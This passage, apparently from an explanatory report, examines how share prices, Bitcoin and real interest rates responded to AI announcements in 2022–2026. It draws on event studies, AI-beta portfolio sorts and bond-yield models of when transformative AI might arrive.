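That same Monday, Anthropic published a blog post about COBOL, an old programming language. Banks, insurers and governments still run COBOL programs on IBM's mainframes. Anyone replacing such a program first has to work out what it does, and Anthropic wrote that this had taken "armies of consultants" years. It claimed that companies could use Claude Code to modernise their COBOL systems in quarters instead. IBM's shares fell 13.2%, their largest one-day loss since October 2000 (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*).

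By that morning, investors could also read "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay of about 7,000 words that Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, had published on Sunday. It was written as if in June 2028, after AI agents had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed and the trouble spread through the financial system. The essay announced no product and stated that it wasn't a prediction.

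Shares in companies that the essay named fell heavily on Monday. American Express lost 7.2%, DoorDash 6.6% and the private equity firm KKR 8.9%, according to CNN figures quoted in a sceptical blog post, Observational Epidemiology's *Traders who have ignored threats to Fed independence, erratic trade policy* (2026). The Dow Jones lost over 800 points, and only 27% of stocks rose, according to TheStreet Pro's *Global intelligence crisis takes the market down*. Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026) attributes the fall partly to uncertainty about trade policy.

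A security company's loss that Monday could therefore reflect a tool from Friday, an essay from Sunday, or the latest news about tariffs. IBM's loss could also reflect the COBOL post. A daily event window cannot separate these possible causes.

### An event study of the COBOL news

News about COBOL makes a good test of whether investors think about how each company earns its money. A consultancy that charges for maintaining old systems should lose if AI does the work, while a bank that pays those charges should gain. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, compared 31 companies in three groups:

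- 8 vendors, which earn money from old systems or from replacing them, such as IBM, Accenture and Cognizant
- 16 financial companies that probably depend on old systems, such as JPMorgan and American Express
- 7 software and infrastructure companies as a control group, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce

Gong fitted the market model to about 100 earlier trading days, using the control group's average return instead of the market's. An abnormal return in this study is therefore a gain or loss relative to other technology shares, and the control group's average abnormal return is zero by construction.

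The first event was an Anthropic webinar on January 27 about using Claude Code in service companies. The second was the COBOL news, which Gong dates to February 24, and the third was Anthropic's March 5 report on AI and the labour market. Each window runs from the day before the event to the day after.

| Event | Vendors' abnormal return | Financial companies' abnormal return | Abnormal volume: vendors / financial / control |
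|---|---|---|---|
| Webinar, January 27 | −2.2% | −1.0% | −0.01 / 0.10 / 0.17 |
| COBOL news, February 24 | −6.4% | −2.6% | 0.73 / 0.37 / 0.70 |
| Labour report, March 5 | 0.0% | −3.1% | 0.38 / 0.23 / 0.52 |

For the volume figures, Gong's formula takes the difference between the logarithm of trading volume and its usual level, and adds up these differences over three days. A figure of 0.73 is equivalent to about 28% more trading than usual each day, 0.70 to about 26%, and 0.37 to about 13%.

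Gong concludes that investors distinguished between business models. Trading in February rose almost as much in the control group as among the vendors, but the vendors' share prices fell much further. In a regression comparing the companies, vendors returned 2.6 percentage points less than otherwise similar companies (standard error 1.3 points), which narrowly misses significance at the customary 5% level. Gong also scored each company by how often terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe" appeared in its official filings. That score had no reliable effect, so investors don't seem to have sold shares in every company that had old code.

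The choice of date weakens this conclusion. When Gong starts the window on February 24 itself, the vendors' two-day loss is only 0.9%. About 5.5 of the 6.4 percentage points must have come on Monday, February 23, when the blog post, the essay and the tariff news all reached investors. IBM explains only part of that day's loss. Even if its abnormal return was the full −13.2%, the other seven vendors lost an average of about 4.4%.

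The financial companies should have gained from cheaper modernisation, but they lost about 2.9% on that Monday relative to the control group. Citrini's essay explains the loss better than COBOL does, since it described a financial crisis and named American Express, one of Gong's 16 companies. Over the next two days the financial companies gained 0.3%, which is in the direction Gong's theory predicts but too small to mean much.

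The control group may also distort the results. Software shares were falling in February, and several of the seven control companies sell software, so the comparison probably understates how much the vendors lost. In March, the comparison may instead overstate the losses. Gong suggests that the labour report made investors think about the cost of reorganising banks and insurers around AI, but a rise in technology shares or bad news for banks that week could also have produced the −3.1%. The vendors' trading volume was normal around the January webinar, so it is doubtful that many investors noticed it.

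The study gives some evidence that the February losses lasted. Over the seven trading days from February 19 to February 27, the vendors lost 7.6% and the financial companies lost 4.8%, more in each case than over the three-day window.

### New facts or new attention

The February falls are hard to explain if prices move only on new facts. Gong cites an Anthropic webinar on modernising old systems in financial services from August 2025, six months before IBM's shares fell sharply. The plug-ins had been public since Friday, but the legal publishers' shares plunged the following Tuesday. Citrini's essay contained no new facts, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called that week's dip possibly the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

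IBM's shares fell 13.2% on Monday, while those of American Express, DoorDash and KKR, which faced no new AI product, fell between 6.6% and 8.9%. If a frightening essay and bad trade news alone can lower an exposed company's shares by 7%, the COBOL post may have caused only about half of IBM's fall. This estimate is crude, because the companies differ in many ways and IBM may have been less exposed to the essay than the companies the essay named.

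Investors who sold because an essay caught their attention were not necessarily making a mistake. An investor can know everything that Claude does without having worked out what it means for a delivery company or a card network, and an essay can supply that reasoning. Four days after the essay appeared, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a rebuttal by economists at Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, who thought its reasoning was bad and accused it of ignoring basic macroeconomics. Investors may also have sold because they expected others to sell, as they may have done after DeepSeek. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager at AGF Investments, said of the legal publishers that sometimes "the market just shoots first and asks questions later".

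The security tool's launch is the best evidence that investors were reacting to new facts. Selling began within minutes of the announcement, before commentators had time to interpret it, and the company that lost the most on the first day sold products similar to the tool. The later losses at Okta and CrowdStrike fit a change in investors' mood better. Over the whole month, the announcements seem to have determined which companies investors worried about, while how far shares fell depended a good deal on how nervous investors already were.

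Prices that move only because of attention should drift back when the attention passes. The vendors' shares didn't drift back within the week, which is slight evidence that investors' beliefs had really changed. But a week is a short test, and AI stayed in the news throughout.

### Bitcoin and the cryptography warning

An AI model can also threaten an asset without competing with it. Bitcoin relies on cryptographic signatures to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of partners because it feared others would misuse it. The cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase and Binance hurried to get access. Bitcoin investors hardly reacted. DL News reported that they had put just under $2 billion into Bitcoin funds over thirty days, the best month since October.

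They reacted very differently in December. On the evening of Wednesday, December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other government bodies warned that advances in AI affected some of the cryptography now in use, and eight technology companies called for a faster move to newer standards. On Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their discoveries. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each lab had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

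| Time | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, December 1, close | about $59,600 |
| Thursday, December 3, low | just below $51,000 |
| Friday, December 4 | $50,330 |
| Saturday, December 5, just before the joint statement | about $43,300 |
| Three minutes after the statement | about $44,700 |
| Saturday, mid-afternoon | about $43,200 |

The Tuesday and Saturday prices come from *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) in The Rupture Brief, a small site that relies on Bitcoin Magazine for its account of the minutes around the statement. Thursday's price comes from Roberts's *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red* (2026), and Friday's from Reuters' *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026).

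Almost all of Bitcoin's 28% loss that week came before Anthropic and OpenAI published anything. Their statement was mildly reassuring, since it described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, and Bitcoin rose about 3% in three minutes. But the statement named no algorithm, so Bitcoin's owners still couldn't tell whether the elliptic-curve cryptography it uses was affected. The gain was gone by mid-afternoon. An event study would therefore show a positive reaction over a three-minute window but none over several hours.

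Bitcoin trades at weekends, so its price could respond immediately, whereas shares in Anthropic couldn't trade until Monday. The timing also kept ordinary company news out of the period being measured, but Bitcoin's price was already unsettled. It had fallen to about $41,400 before the statement, according to CoinDesk figures cited by the Chinese news site ifeng in *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026).

Several other things had pushed the price down. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote on social media that people should assume anything using elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. Someone moved 200 bitcoins out of wallets untouched for 17 years. This looked at first like a theft, but Roberts thinks an early owner was probably seeking better security. The investor Martin Shkreli spread a claim that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to match quantum computers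 at breaking such codes, but OpenAI researchers denied it. Traders who had borrowed money to bet on higher prices made the fall steeper, because exchanges automatically sell their holdings when losses grow too large. Exchanges closed $3.66 billion of those bets in one day. AFP's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) notes that expectations about interest rates were also unsettling markets.

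Even so, trading within the cryptocurrency market suggests that investors were worried about cryptography. While Bitcoin fell, they bought currencies that advertise protection against quantum computers, or plan to offer it. By Friday, Zcash had gained around 30% in a day and the smaller Quantus nearly 40%. If investors had been selling risky assets in general, those currencies would have fallen too. The bank Standard Chartered estimates that about 2 million bitcoins, only about a tenth of the total, sit in wallets whose public keys are already exposed. A breakthrough might let a thief work out the owner's secret key from the public one. Bitcoin's price fell by much more than a tenth, perhaps because a large theft would destroy trust in the remaining coins.

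### What investors believed

Shares in cybersecurity companies rose in December, in the week of the NSA's warning. They had fallen in February because AI had become better at finding flaws in software. The two reactions are consistent if investors were thinking about particular products. They may have seen the February tool as a possible replacement for what security companies sell, and the December danger as a reason for customers to buy more protection.

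The February losses were similarly narrow. In Citrini's story, office workers lose their jobs and stop spending, which would ruin retailers. Yet TheStreet Pro reports that retailers, drug companies and Apple were among the safe havens on the Monday after the essay appeared. The falls in American Express and KKR suggest that some investors took the financial part of the story seriously, but most seem to have read the essay as a list of businesses that AI could displace and ignored its forecast for the economy. Investors who had come to expect AI that could do nearly all human work would have had reason to revalue almost every company, including the retailers.

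A share price can also fall sharply without investors being very confident that displacement is coming. In the earlier example, a company's shares are worth $100, with a first payment of $5, growth of 3% and a required return of 8%. If investors decide that in every year from now on there is a 1% chance that AI will permanently eliminate the company's profits, the first expected payment falls to $4.95 and the price falls to 4.95/(1.08 − 1.03 × 0.99), or about $82. That 18% loss is as large as the one Thomson Reuters suffered on February 3, yet these investors think the company has about a 90% chance of surviving the next ten years. The shares would fall by the same amount if investors saw an 18% chance that the profits would vanish at once. Investors' concern with tools already on sale suggests that they were thinking of the near future, but we can't tell from the size of the fall how soon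 they expected the damage.

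## Share-price studies that pool many model releases

The share-price falls after DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's plug-ins became famous because they were so large, which makes them a poor guide to how investors usually respond to AI news. Hardly anyone writes about launches that didn't move share prices. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing releases without looking at share prices and averaging the returns around all of them.

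Averaging also reduces the effect of unrelated news, which pushes prices up around some releases and down around others. In a study of 29 releases described below, the measured effect typically varied by about 2.8 percentage points from one release to the next. The standard error of the average is that figure divided by √29, or about half a point. But an average can hide real reactions. If a cheaper model lowers chip makers' shares by 3% and a more capable one raises them by 3%, the average effect is zero.

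### ChatGPT's launch

Researchers can also pool many companies around a single launch. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They wanted to know whether investors favoured companies whose employees did work that AI could speed up or take over, so they first had to score each company's workforce:

1. They took 19,265 descriptions of tasks from O*NET, a US government database that lists about 22 tasks for each occupation.
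2. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. The possible answers were no, yes with ChatGPT as it was, yes with extra software or data, and yes if the tool could also process images.
3. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, and then for each company, using employment data compiled from millions of public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn.
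4. They sorted the companies into five groups by score and compared the shares of the most exposed fifth with those of the least exposed fifth.

The most exposed companies outperformed by over 0.4% a day for two weeks. Eisfeldt and colleagues put the total at 5% in the current version of their paper, last revised in January 2026. The gap kept widening and passed 9% by the end of March 2023. Investors may have needed months to work out which companies would benefit, but some of the later gains could be a reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released by then.

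The average hides large differences between industries. Finance companies lost value overall, but the more exposed ones did better than the less exposed ones. In real estate, the more exposed companies did worse. Exposure made no clear difference in mining and construction, where much of the work is physical.

IBM had the highest score among the largest US companies. Investors in 2022 mostly treated a high score as good news, presumably because AI would let a company do the same work more cheaply. In February 2026, investors sold IBM's shares, apparently because they feared that its customers could use AI to do the work themselves. The score counts the tasks that AI could do but doesn't measure who would keep the savings, so it can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

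The original paper left open whether AI would replace the exposed workers or make them more valuable. The current version separates an occupation's core tasks from its supplementary ones and looks at companies' hiring and profits after the launch. The results suggest replacement. Share prices also rose more for companies with more data of their own, and the gain wasn't limited to companies that sell AI products.

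This evidence covers only one launch and one fortnight, which the researchers chose knowing how important ChatGPT had become. Exposed companies also tend to pay higher wages, own fewer physical assets and have high share prices relative to their assets. Any news that helped such companies in early December 2022 would look like an effect of ChatGPT. Comparing companies within the same industry gives a gap of about the same size, but doesn't fully solve this problem, because exposed companies differ from their competitors in the same ways.

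### Shares that move with AI use

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured companies' exposure to AI by whether their shares tend to rise in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast, rather than by looking at jobs. Their usage data come from the model marketplace OpenRouter and cover 380 trillion tokens on more than 400 models between January 2024 and April 2026. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use.

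The AI factor is an index that combines weekly growth in tokens, dollars spent and the number of users. The three series are put on a common scale and given weights of 0.665, 0.559 and 0.496, respectively. These weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination that best captures how several series move together. The index captures 56.5% of the variation in the three series.

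They then added the AI factor to the market model:

R = a + b × (market return) + β × (AI factor)

R is a share's weekly return, and both returns are measured after subtracting the interest on safe short-term debt. The new coefficient, β, is the company's AI beta. When AI use grows quickly, a company with a positive AI beta tends to have a higher share return than the market model predicts. Borri and colleagues re-estimated AI beta every week from the latest 13 weeks of data.

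Each week from March 2024 to March 2026, the study sorted about 3,400 US companies into five groups by AI beta and measured each group's return over the following week, giving larger companies more weight. The highest group earned 0.441% a week more than safe debt, while the lowest earned 0.163% less. The gap of 0.604 percentage points a week comes to more than 30% a year. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.97 points, so the direction is reasonably clear but the size isn't. When all companies are weighted equally, the gap shrinks to 0.293 points and is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

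The gap may simply reflect the technology boom. Borri and colleagues tested this by re-estimating AI betas while controlling for other returns. The gap was 48.7 basis points after controlling for technology shares and 53.1 for funds that hold AI and robotics shares. Controlling for chip makers' shares reduced it to 35.0. Adjusting further for company size, value, profitability, investment and recent share-price gains brought that down to 26.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chip boom may therefore explain a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

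Some of the AI betas are also hard to interpret. Western Digital, which makes data storage, and the power company NRG have betas near the top of the S&P 500, as one would expect if AI use requires data centres. But the beta for AMD, which sells AI chips, is near the bottom, and the average for technology companies is about zero. With three coefficients to estimate from 13 weeks of data, some of these results are surely due to chance. When the researchers pulled extreme betas towards the average to allow for this, the gap was still 46.2 basis points.

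Across occupations, AI betas are also almost unrelated to the kind of exposure that Eisfeldt and colleagues measured, with a correlation below 0.08. A company can employ many people whose work AI could do without its shares rising when AI use grows. AI betas seem to be higher for occupations that involve a lot of communication than for those that involve a lot of analysis, but these skills explain only a small part of the differences.

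Another weakness, which Borri and colleagues acknowledge, is that developers and other sophisticated users are probably overrepresented among OpenRouter's customers. Even a small group's usage can be a useful signal of growth elsewhere, but developers who try every new model may make OpenRouter's traffic jump in weeks when most businesses don't change their use of AI. The gap was 51.6 basis points for betas based on the use of closed models and 23.0 for betas based on the use of open-weight models. This could mean that investors care more about the most advanced AI, but each estimate has a standard error of around 20 basis points, so the difference could well be due to chance.

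### Returns around 65 releases

Borri and colleagues next looked at 29 releases from five frontier labs (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 from other developers, such as xAI, Mistral and Alibaba. For each release, they calculated how much the high-beta group outperformed the low-beta group. Windows are in trading days, and an asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

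| Releases and adjustment | One day before to one day after | Release day and next day | Release day to five days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs, no adjustment | 1.13%* | 0.70% | 1.73%* |
| Frontier labs, market model | 1.09%* | 0.68% | 1.23%* |
| Frontier labs, five factors and momentum | 0.61% | 0.45% | 0.93% |
| Other developers, no adjustment | 0.46% | 0.38% | 0.98%* |
| Other developers, market model | 0.29% | 0.19% | 0.71% |
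| Other developers, five factors and momentum | 0.28% | 0.15% | 0.25% |

The last adjustment in each group again allows for company size, value, profitability, investment and recent share-price gains (momentum). The paper's main text gives the effect of frontier releases as 1.7% without adjustment and 0.9% with the fullest adjustment, both over the longest window in the table. A chart in the paper shows about 3.5% for frontier labs and 2% for the others, because it runs from five days before the release to ten days after and makes no adjustment.

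The unadjusted figures exaggerate the effect of releases because high-beta companies outperformed by 60.4 basis points in an average week. That is about 0.7% over the six trading days of the longest window in the table, and 1.9% over the 16 days in the chart, where it accounts for nearly the whole effect shown for the other developers. After the fullest adjustment, none of the results for frontier labs is statistically significant at the 5% level, although the 0.93% comes close. The difference between frontier labs and other developers is only about one standard error, so the data don't firmly establish that investors respond more to frontier labs.

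A separate test by Borri and colleagues supports some effect. When they left out every week with a frontier-lab release, the weekly gap fell from 60.4 to 34.3 basis points. About a quarter of the weeks contained such a release, so the gap in those weeks must have averaged roughly 140 basis points and accounted for more than half of the total.

The models themselves may not have caused the difference. The window for a Gemini update that Google released on February 19, 2026 also includes the launch of Anthropic's security tool, the COBOL post and the Citrini essay. The date used for DeepSeek's R1 also affects the results. R1 has two entries in the release calendar, but these results count it only once, from January 20, 2025, so the crash in chip shares falls just inside the longest window and outside the two shorter ones.

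Researchers also have to decide which releases count as major and how to date them. Andrews and Farboodi include OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, but Borri and colleagues do not. The two teams date Gemini 2.0 seven weeks apart, because one used its announcement in December 2024 and the other used the release of the Flash version in January 2025. Neither choice is clearly wrong, but with so few releases, changing a few dates could change the result.

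### The S&P 500 and Nvidia

Andrews and Farboodi, whose main subject is government bonds, also examined the S&P 500 and Nvidia around the dates of 30 releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They compared the price changes with those around randomly chosen dates in the same years. Although releases move some shares a lot, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved unusually, apart from brief stretches early in the window. This was true whether or not forecasters had taken the release as a sign of faster progress.

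Both findings can be true, because a release can shift value between companies without changing the total. Suppose the high-beta and low-beta groups are each worth $10 trillion, and a launch raises the first by 0.5% and lowers the second by 0.5%. One group gains $50 billion and the other loses $50 billion, so their combined value stays the same. Their returns differ by 1 percentage point, about the size of the adjusted effect in the table. Nvidia's share price could also stay flat if opposite effects on the demand for chips cancelled out.

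However, the test of the S&P 500 and Nvidia could easily have missed a real effect, because it measured returns over 61 trading days, from 30 days before each release to 30 days after. If the S&P 500's daily return has a standard deviation of 1%, its 61-day return has a standard deviation of about 7.8%. The average for the 17 releases that forecasters treated as good news about progress would then have a standard error of 1.9%, even if the windows didn't overlap. The average rise would have to be nearly 4% to be distinguishable from chance. For Nvidia, assuming a daily standard deviation of 3%, it would have to be about 11%. Comparing high-beta with low-beta companies doesn't solve this problem, because the comparison also excludes any rise common to all shares. The two studies are therefore consistent with investors expecting AI mainly to redistribute profits, but they don't rule out a modest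 rise in the whole market.

### Expected gains in software engineering

*The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab, 2026) tries to estimate from share prices how much investors expect AI to raise productivity in software engineering. According to Borri and colleagues, the estimate is based on how strongly companies' shares move with an index of AI shares.

An invented example shows how a share price can contain such a forecast. Suppose one company's future spending on software engineers has a present value equal to 20% of its market value, while the figure for an otherwise identical company is 5%. If investors come to expect AI to make this work 10% cheaper, the first company's shares should rise by 2% and the second's by 0.5%. Someone who sees only the 1.5-point difference in returns can recover the 10% by dividing it by the 15-point difference in engineering costs.

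Real companies are rarely so similar, so any estimate of this kind has to separate the effect of cheaper engineering from other influences. Competition may force companies to pass the savings on to customers, in which case their shares would rise less and the method would understate the gain. Software companies employ many engineers but also sell products that AI might replace, as investors feared in February 2026. An index of AI shares can also rise because interest rates fall, which would lift the shares of other companies whose profits lie far in the future.

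### A reward for risk or a run of surprises

The extra 60.4 basis points that high-beta companies returned could reflect either compensation for risk or investors' surprise at AI progress. Investors may have demanded a higher return for holding shares that would lose value if AI fell short of expectations. In that case, they weren't necessarily surprised, and the gap should last as long as they dislike the risk. Alternatively, AI may have advanced faster than investors expected, so high-beta shares rose as investors corrected their forecasts. The gap should then disappear once the forecasts are right.

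Economic theory doesn't settle the matter, or even whether the reward for risk should be positive. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might buy shares that rise when AI advances, as insurance. If enough investors did this, they would bid up high-beta shares and accept a lower return on them, which is the opposite of what happened.

Borri and colleagues leave both explanations open. They say the larger gap around releases suggests changing expectations, while the 34.3 basis points that remain in other weeks show that releases can't explain the whole gap. But investors also learn about AI in weeks without a release, from company earnings, new tools and reports of how many people use them, so surprises could just as easily cause a gap in those weeks.

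The size of the gap is better evidence. A reward of more than 30% a year would be several times what investors have historically earned for holding shares instead of safe bonds, and it is hard to believe they needed that much to accept this one risk. Surprises and luck are more plausible explanations, since the period covers only 108 weeks, most of them during a boom in AI shares. The much smaller gap abroad also supports this explanation. It was 10 basis points a week in other developed markets, compared with 29.3 in the US when every company counts equally. If surprises explain most of the gap, investors repeatedly underestimated how much AI would help some companies relative to others. They could have made that mistake whether or not they expected AI to transform the economy within a few years.

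## What prices should show if investors expect transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI that greatly changes living standards for a long time, through much faster growth or catastrophe. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines the threshold as world economic growth of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate, or human extinction. To learn investors' AI timelines, meaning their beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, economists need a price that those beliefs would push in a known direction, which rules out share prices.

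### Why share prices are a poor gauge

A company gains from transformative AI only if it survives and keeps the profits. Chow and colleagues point out that shares are worthless if AI kills everyone, so a share price might not move if investors become more confident that AI is near but less confident that it is safe. A government might also nationalise a company whose technology had become very powerful, and some labs had promised to limit their profits.

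Competition can also erode the profits. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and AI cuts the cost to $20,000. If only one accounting firm has the AI, it can keep most of the $80,000 saving. If every firm has it, they undercut one another until customers pay little more than $20,000. The saving is the same, but accounting shares rise only in the first case. The company that gains most may also be a lab whose shares aren't yet publicly traded, as Anthropic's weren't until November 2026.

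Even a company that keeps all its gains can fall in value, because faster growth tends to raise interest rates. In the earlier example, a share with a first payment of $5 was worth $100. If faster economic growth raises the company's own growth from 3% to 4% and the required return from 8% to 10%, the price falls to 5/(0.10 − 0.04), or about $83.

### Why economists look to interest rates

A government bond pays its owner the same amount whichever company leads in AI. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures, so the yield rises when the price falls. The US also sells inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real yield, the return after inflation.

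The link to AI comes from people's decisions about saving. Someone can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. The loan brings back 1 + r dollars, but those dollars may be worth less to the lender, who is impatient, might be dead by then, and will probably be richer. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to a person who consumes C. Here γ (gamma) measures aversion to uneven consumption. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. People adjust their saving until spending and lending are equally attractive:

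1 = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − δ) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk that a catastrophe kills everyone, and C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next. If consumption growth follows a bell curve with average g and standard deviation s, taking logarithms gives, approximately:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²s²

The real interest rate equals impatience, plus the yearly risk of catastrophe, plus expected growth multiplied by aversion to uneven consumption, minus a term for uncertainty. Uncertainty lowers the rate because losing a tenth of your income hurts more than gaining a tenth helps, so people save more when the future is harder to predict.

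The table changes one belief at a time, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1.

| Belief | ρ | δ | γg | ½γ²s² | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: growth of 2%, standard deviation of 2% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0.02% | 3.0% |
| Expected growth rises to 5% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 0.02% | 6.0% |
| Extinction risk rises to 2% a year | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0.02% | 5.0% |
| Standard deviation of growth rises to 10% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

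A 2% yearly risk of extinction adds up to about 45% over thirty years. The effect of uncertainty grows with the square of γ, so it can matter much more than it seems to here. If γ is 3, the same increase in uncertainty lowers the interest rate by 4.3 points, which cancels the effect of a 1.4-point rise in expected growth. The value of γ also determines how share prices respond to good news about growth. When γ is above 1, interest rates rise by more than growth does, so the average share loses value, as in the $83 example.

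Only extinction counts towards δ. If people live through a disaster and the government still pays its debts, a safe bond becomes more valuable because its owners need the money badly. Fear of such a disaster therefore lowers real yields.

The formula works best for long-term yields. Central banks largely set interest rates for horizons of a year or two, and a high rate over that period slows growth instead of reflecting it.

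### The argument from low yields

Chow and colleagues first argued in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that explosive growth and extinction would both give people less reason to save, so lenders would demand high real yields if they expected either. Yet the 30-year US real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. These low yields suggested that investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades. If they were wrong, anyone who recognized the mistake could profit.

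The post quantified this with a version of the formula in which the arrival date is uncertain. It assumes that growth is 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, when there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. If investors were sure that transformative AI would never arrive, the 30-year real yield would be 2.8%.

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real yield |
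|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (based on a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra) | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

In the last three rows, the rise is close to the average yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. Even odds of arrival within five years, for example, mean a chance of about 13% a year. The two are close because a dollar is almost worthless after arrival, either because nobody is alive to spend it or because everyone is so rich that it hardly matters. The chance of arrival therefore works much like δ in the formula. The chance of extinction makes little difference for the same reason. Raising it from 0% to 100% moves the predicted yield under Cotra's forecast only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

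The argument assumes that real yields respond to expected growth. Chow and colleagues tested this in their November 2023 paper, using ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. They compared the growth forecasts with yields on inflation-linked bonds and, for a larger group of countries, with ordinary yields minus expected inflation. They adjusted both sets of yields for default risk.

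Yields on inflation-linked bonds were 0.60 percentage points higher when the growth forecast was one point higher. Chow and colleagues trust changes over time more than differences in levels, because their estimates of default risk are imprecise. When a country's growth forecast rose by one point over five years, its real yield rose by 0.40 points on the first measure and 0.89 on the second. The direction was the same in all the tests of levels and changes, but growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in yield changes.

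Their average estimate of the response was 0.53 points, about half of what the worked example assumes. At 30% growth, that would still mean a rise of about 15 points, though growth that fast is far outside the data. Andrews and Farboodi note that earlier studies, which used shorter-term interest rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship. The June 2026 version of the paper, now called *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, keeps the central claim. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it finds that real yields rise with both the growth forecasters expect and the growth that follows.

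Yields have risen since the first post. Halperin said the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years, in an interview recorded on March 31 (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Mercatus Center, 2026). *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives a yield of 2.7% for May. The yield has risen about 1.1 points since the end of 2022. The 2023 model predicts that increase for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, assuming nothing else changed.

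In March 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that artificial general intelligence would arrive around 2028. If investors shared this view and expected it to be transformative, real yields would be well above 10% under the model. Investors don't seem to expect a sudden change in the early 2030s either. In May 2026 bond prices implied a real rate of only about 2% for the five years starting in 2031, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*.

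Halperin's own conclusion is narrower than the first post's. He thinks yields show that investors aren't confident of 30% growth in the next twenty years or so. But he says it would be hard to tell from yields whether they expect 5% growth, which would already be astounding for the US.

### Would yields reveal short timelines?

If yields are too low, investors can bet on a rise by selling long-term bonds short, which means borrowing the bonds, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Chow and colleagues give the example of a fund of long-term TIPS that loses about 20% of its value for each percentage point that yields rise, so a three-point rise would cost it 60%. They put the value at stake across the whole US Treasury market at $1 trillion or more, and doubt that professional investors would pass up that much money. Someone who made this bet at the end of 2022 would have gained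 about a fifth by March 2026, before interest and fees, whether or not AI caused the rise in yields.

But the theory itself implies that winning the bet is worth little once transformative AI arrives, because people will be either extinct or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. The bet is therefore useful only if other investors change their minds well before then, which could take many years. Chow and colleagues reply that people who expect transformative AI soon can instead borrow and spend the money now, which benefits them even if yields never adjust. That works for someone who can borrow at close to the government's rate, but most people pay much more, so they can do little to correct the price.

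Readers of the 2023 post raised a more basic objection. One argued that bond prices couldn't reflect the probability of transformative AI because bond traders had never estimated it. Another noted that Jane Street, a trading firm where many people read about AI risk, doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. The post's defenders answered that investors have a strong incentive to look for important possibilities they have ignored. Neither side could prove its case, but DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for a month before chip shares fell, so investors can be slow to use information about AI.

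The objection has weakened somewhat since then. By 2026, PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, was weighing AI's effect on real interest rates in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*. It thought AI might lower them in the medium term, as investors sought safety. A Reuters columnist reported in May 2026 that Barclays and the Institute of International Finance expected AI to raise them. Treasury yields have also moved around model releases, although downwards. So bond buyers do think about AI, but these discussions are mostly about ordinary productivity gains. Perhaps few of them have seriously considered growth of 30%.

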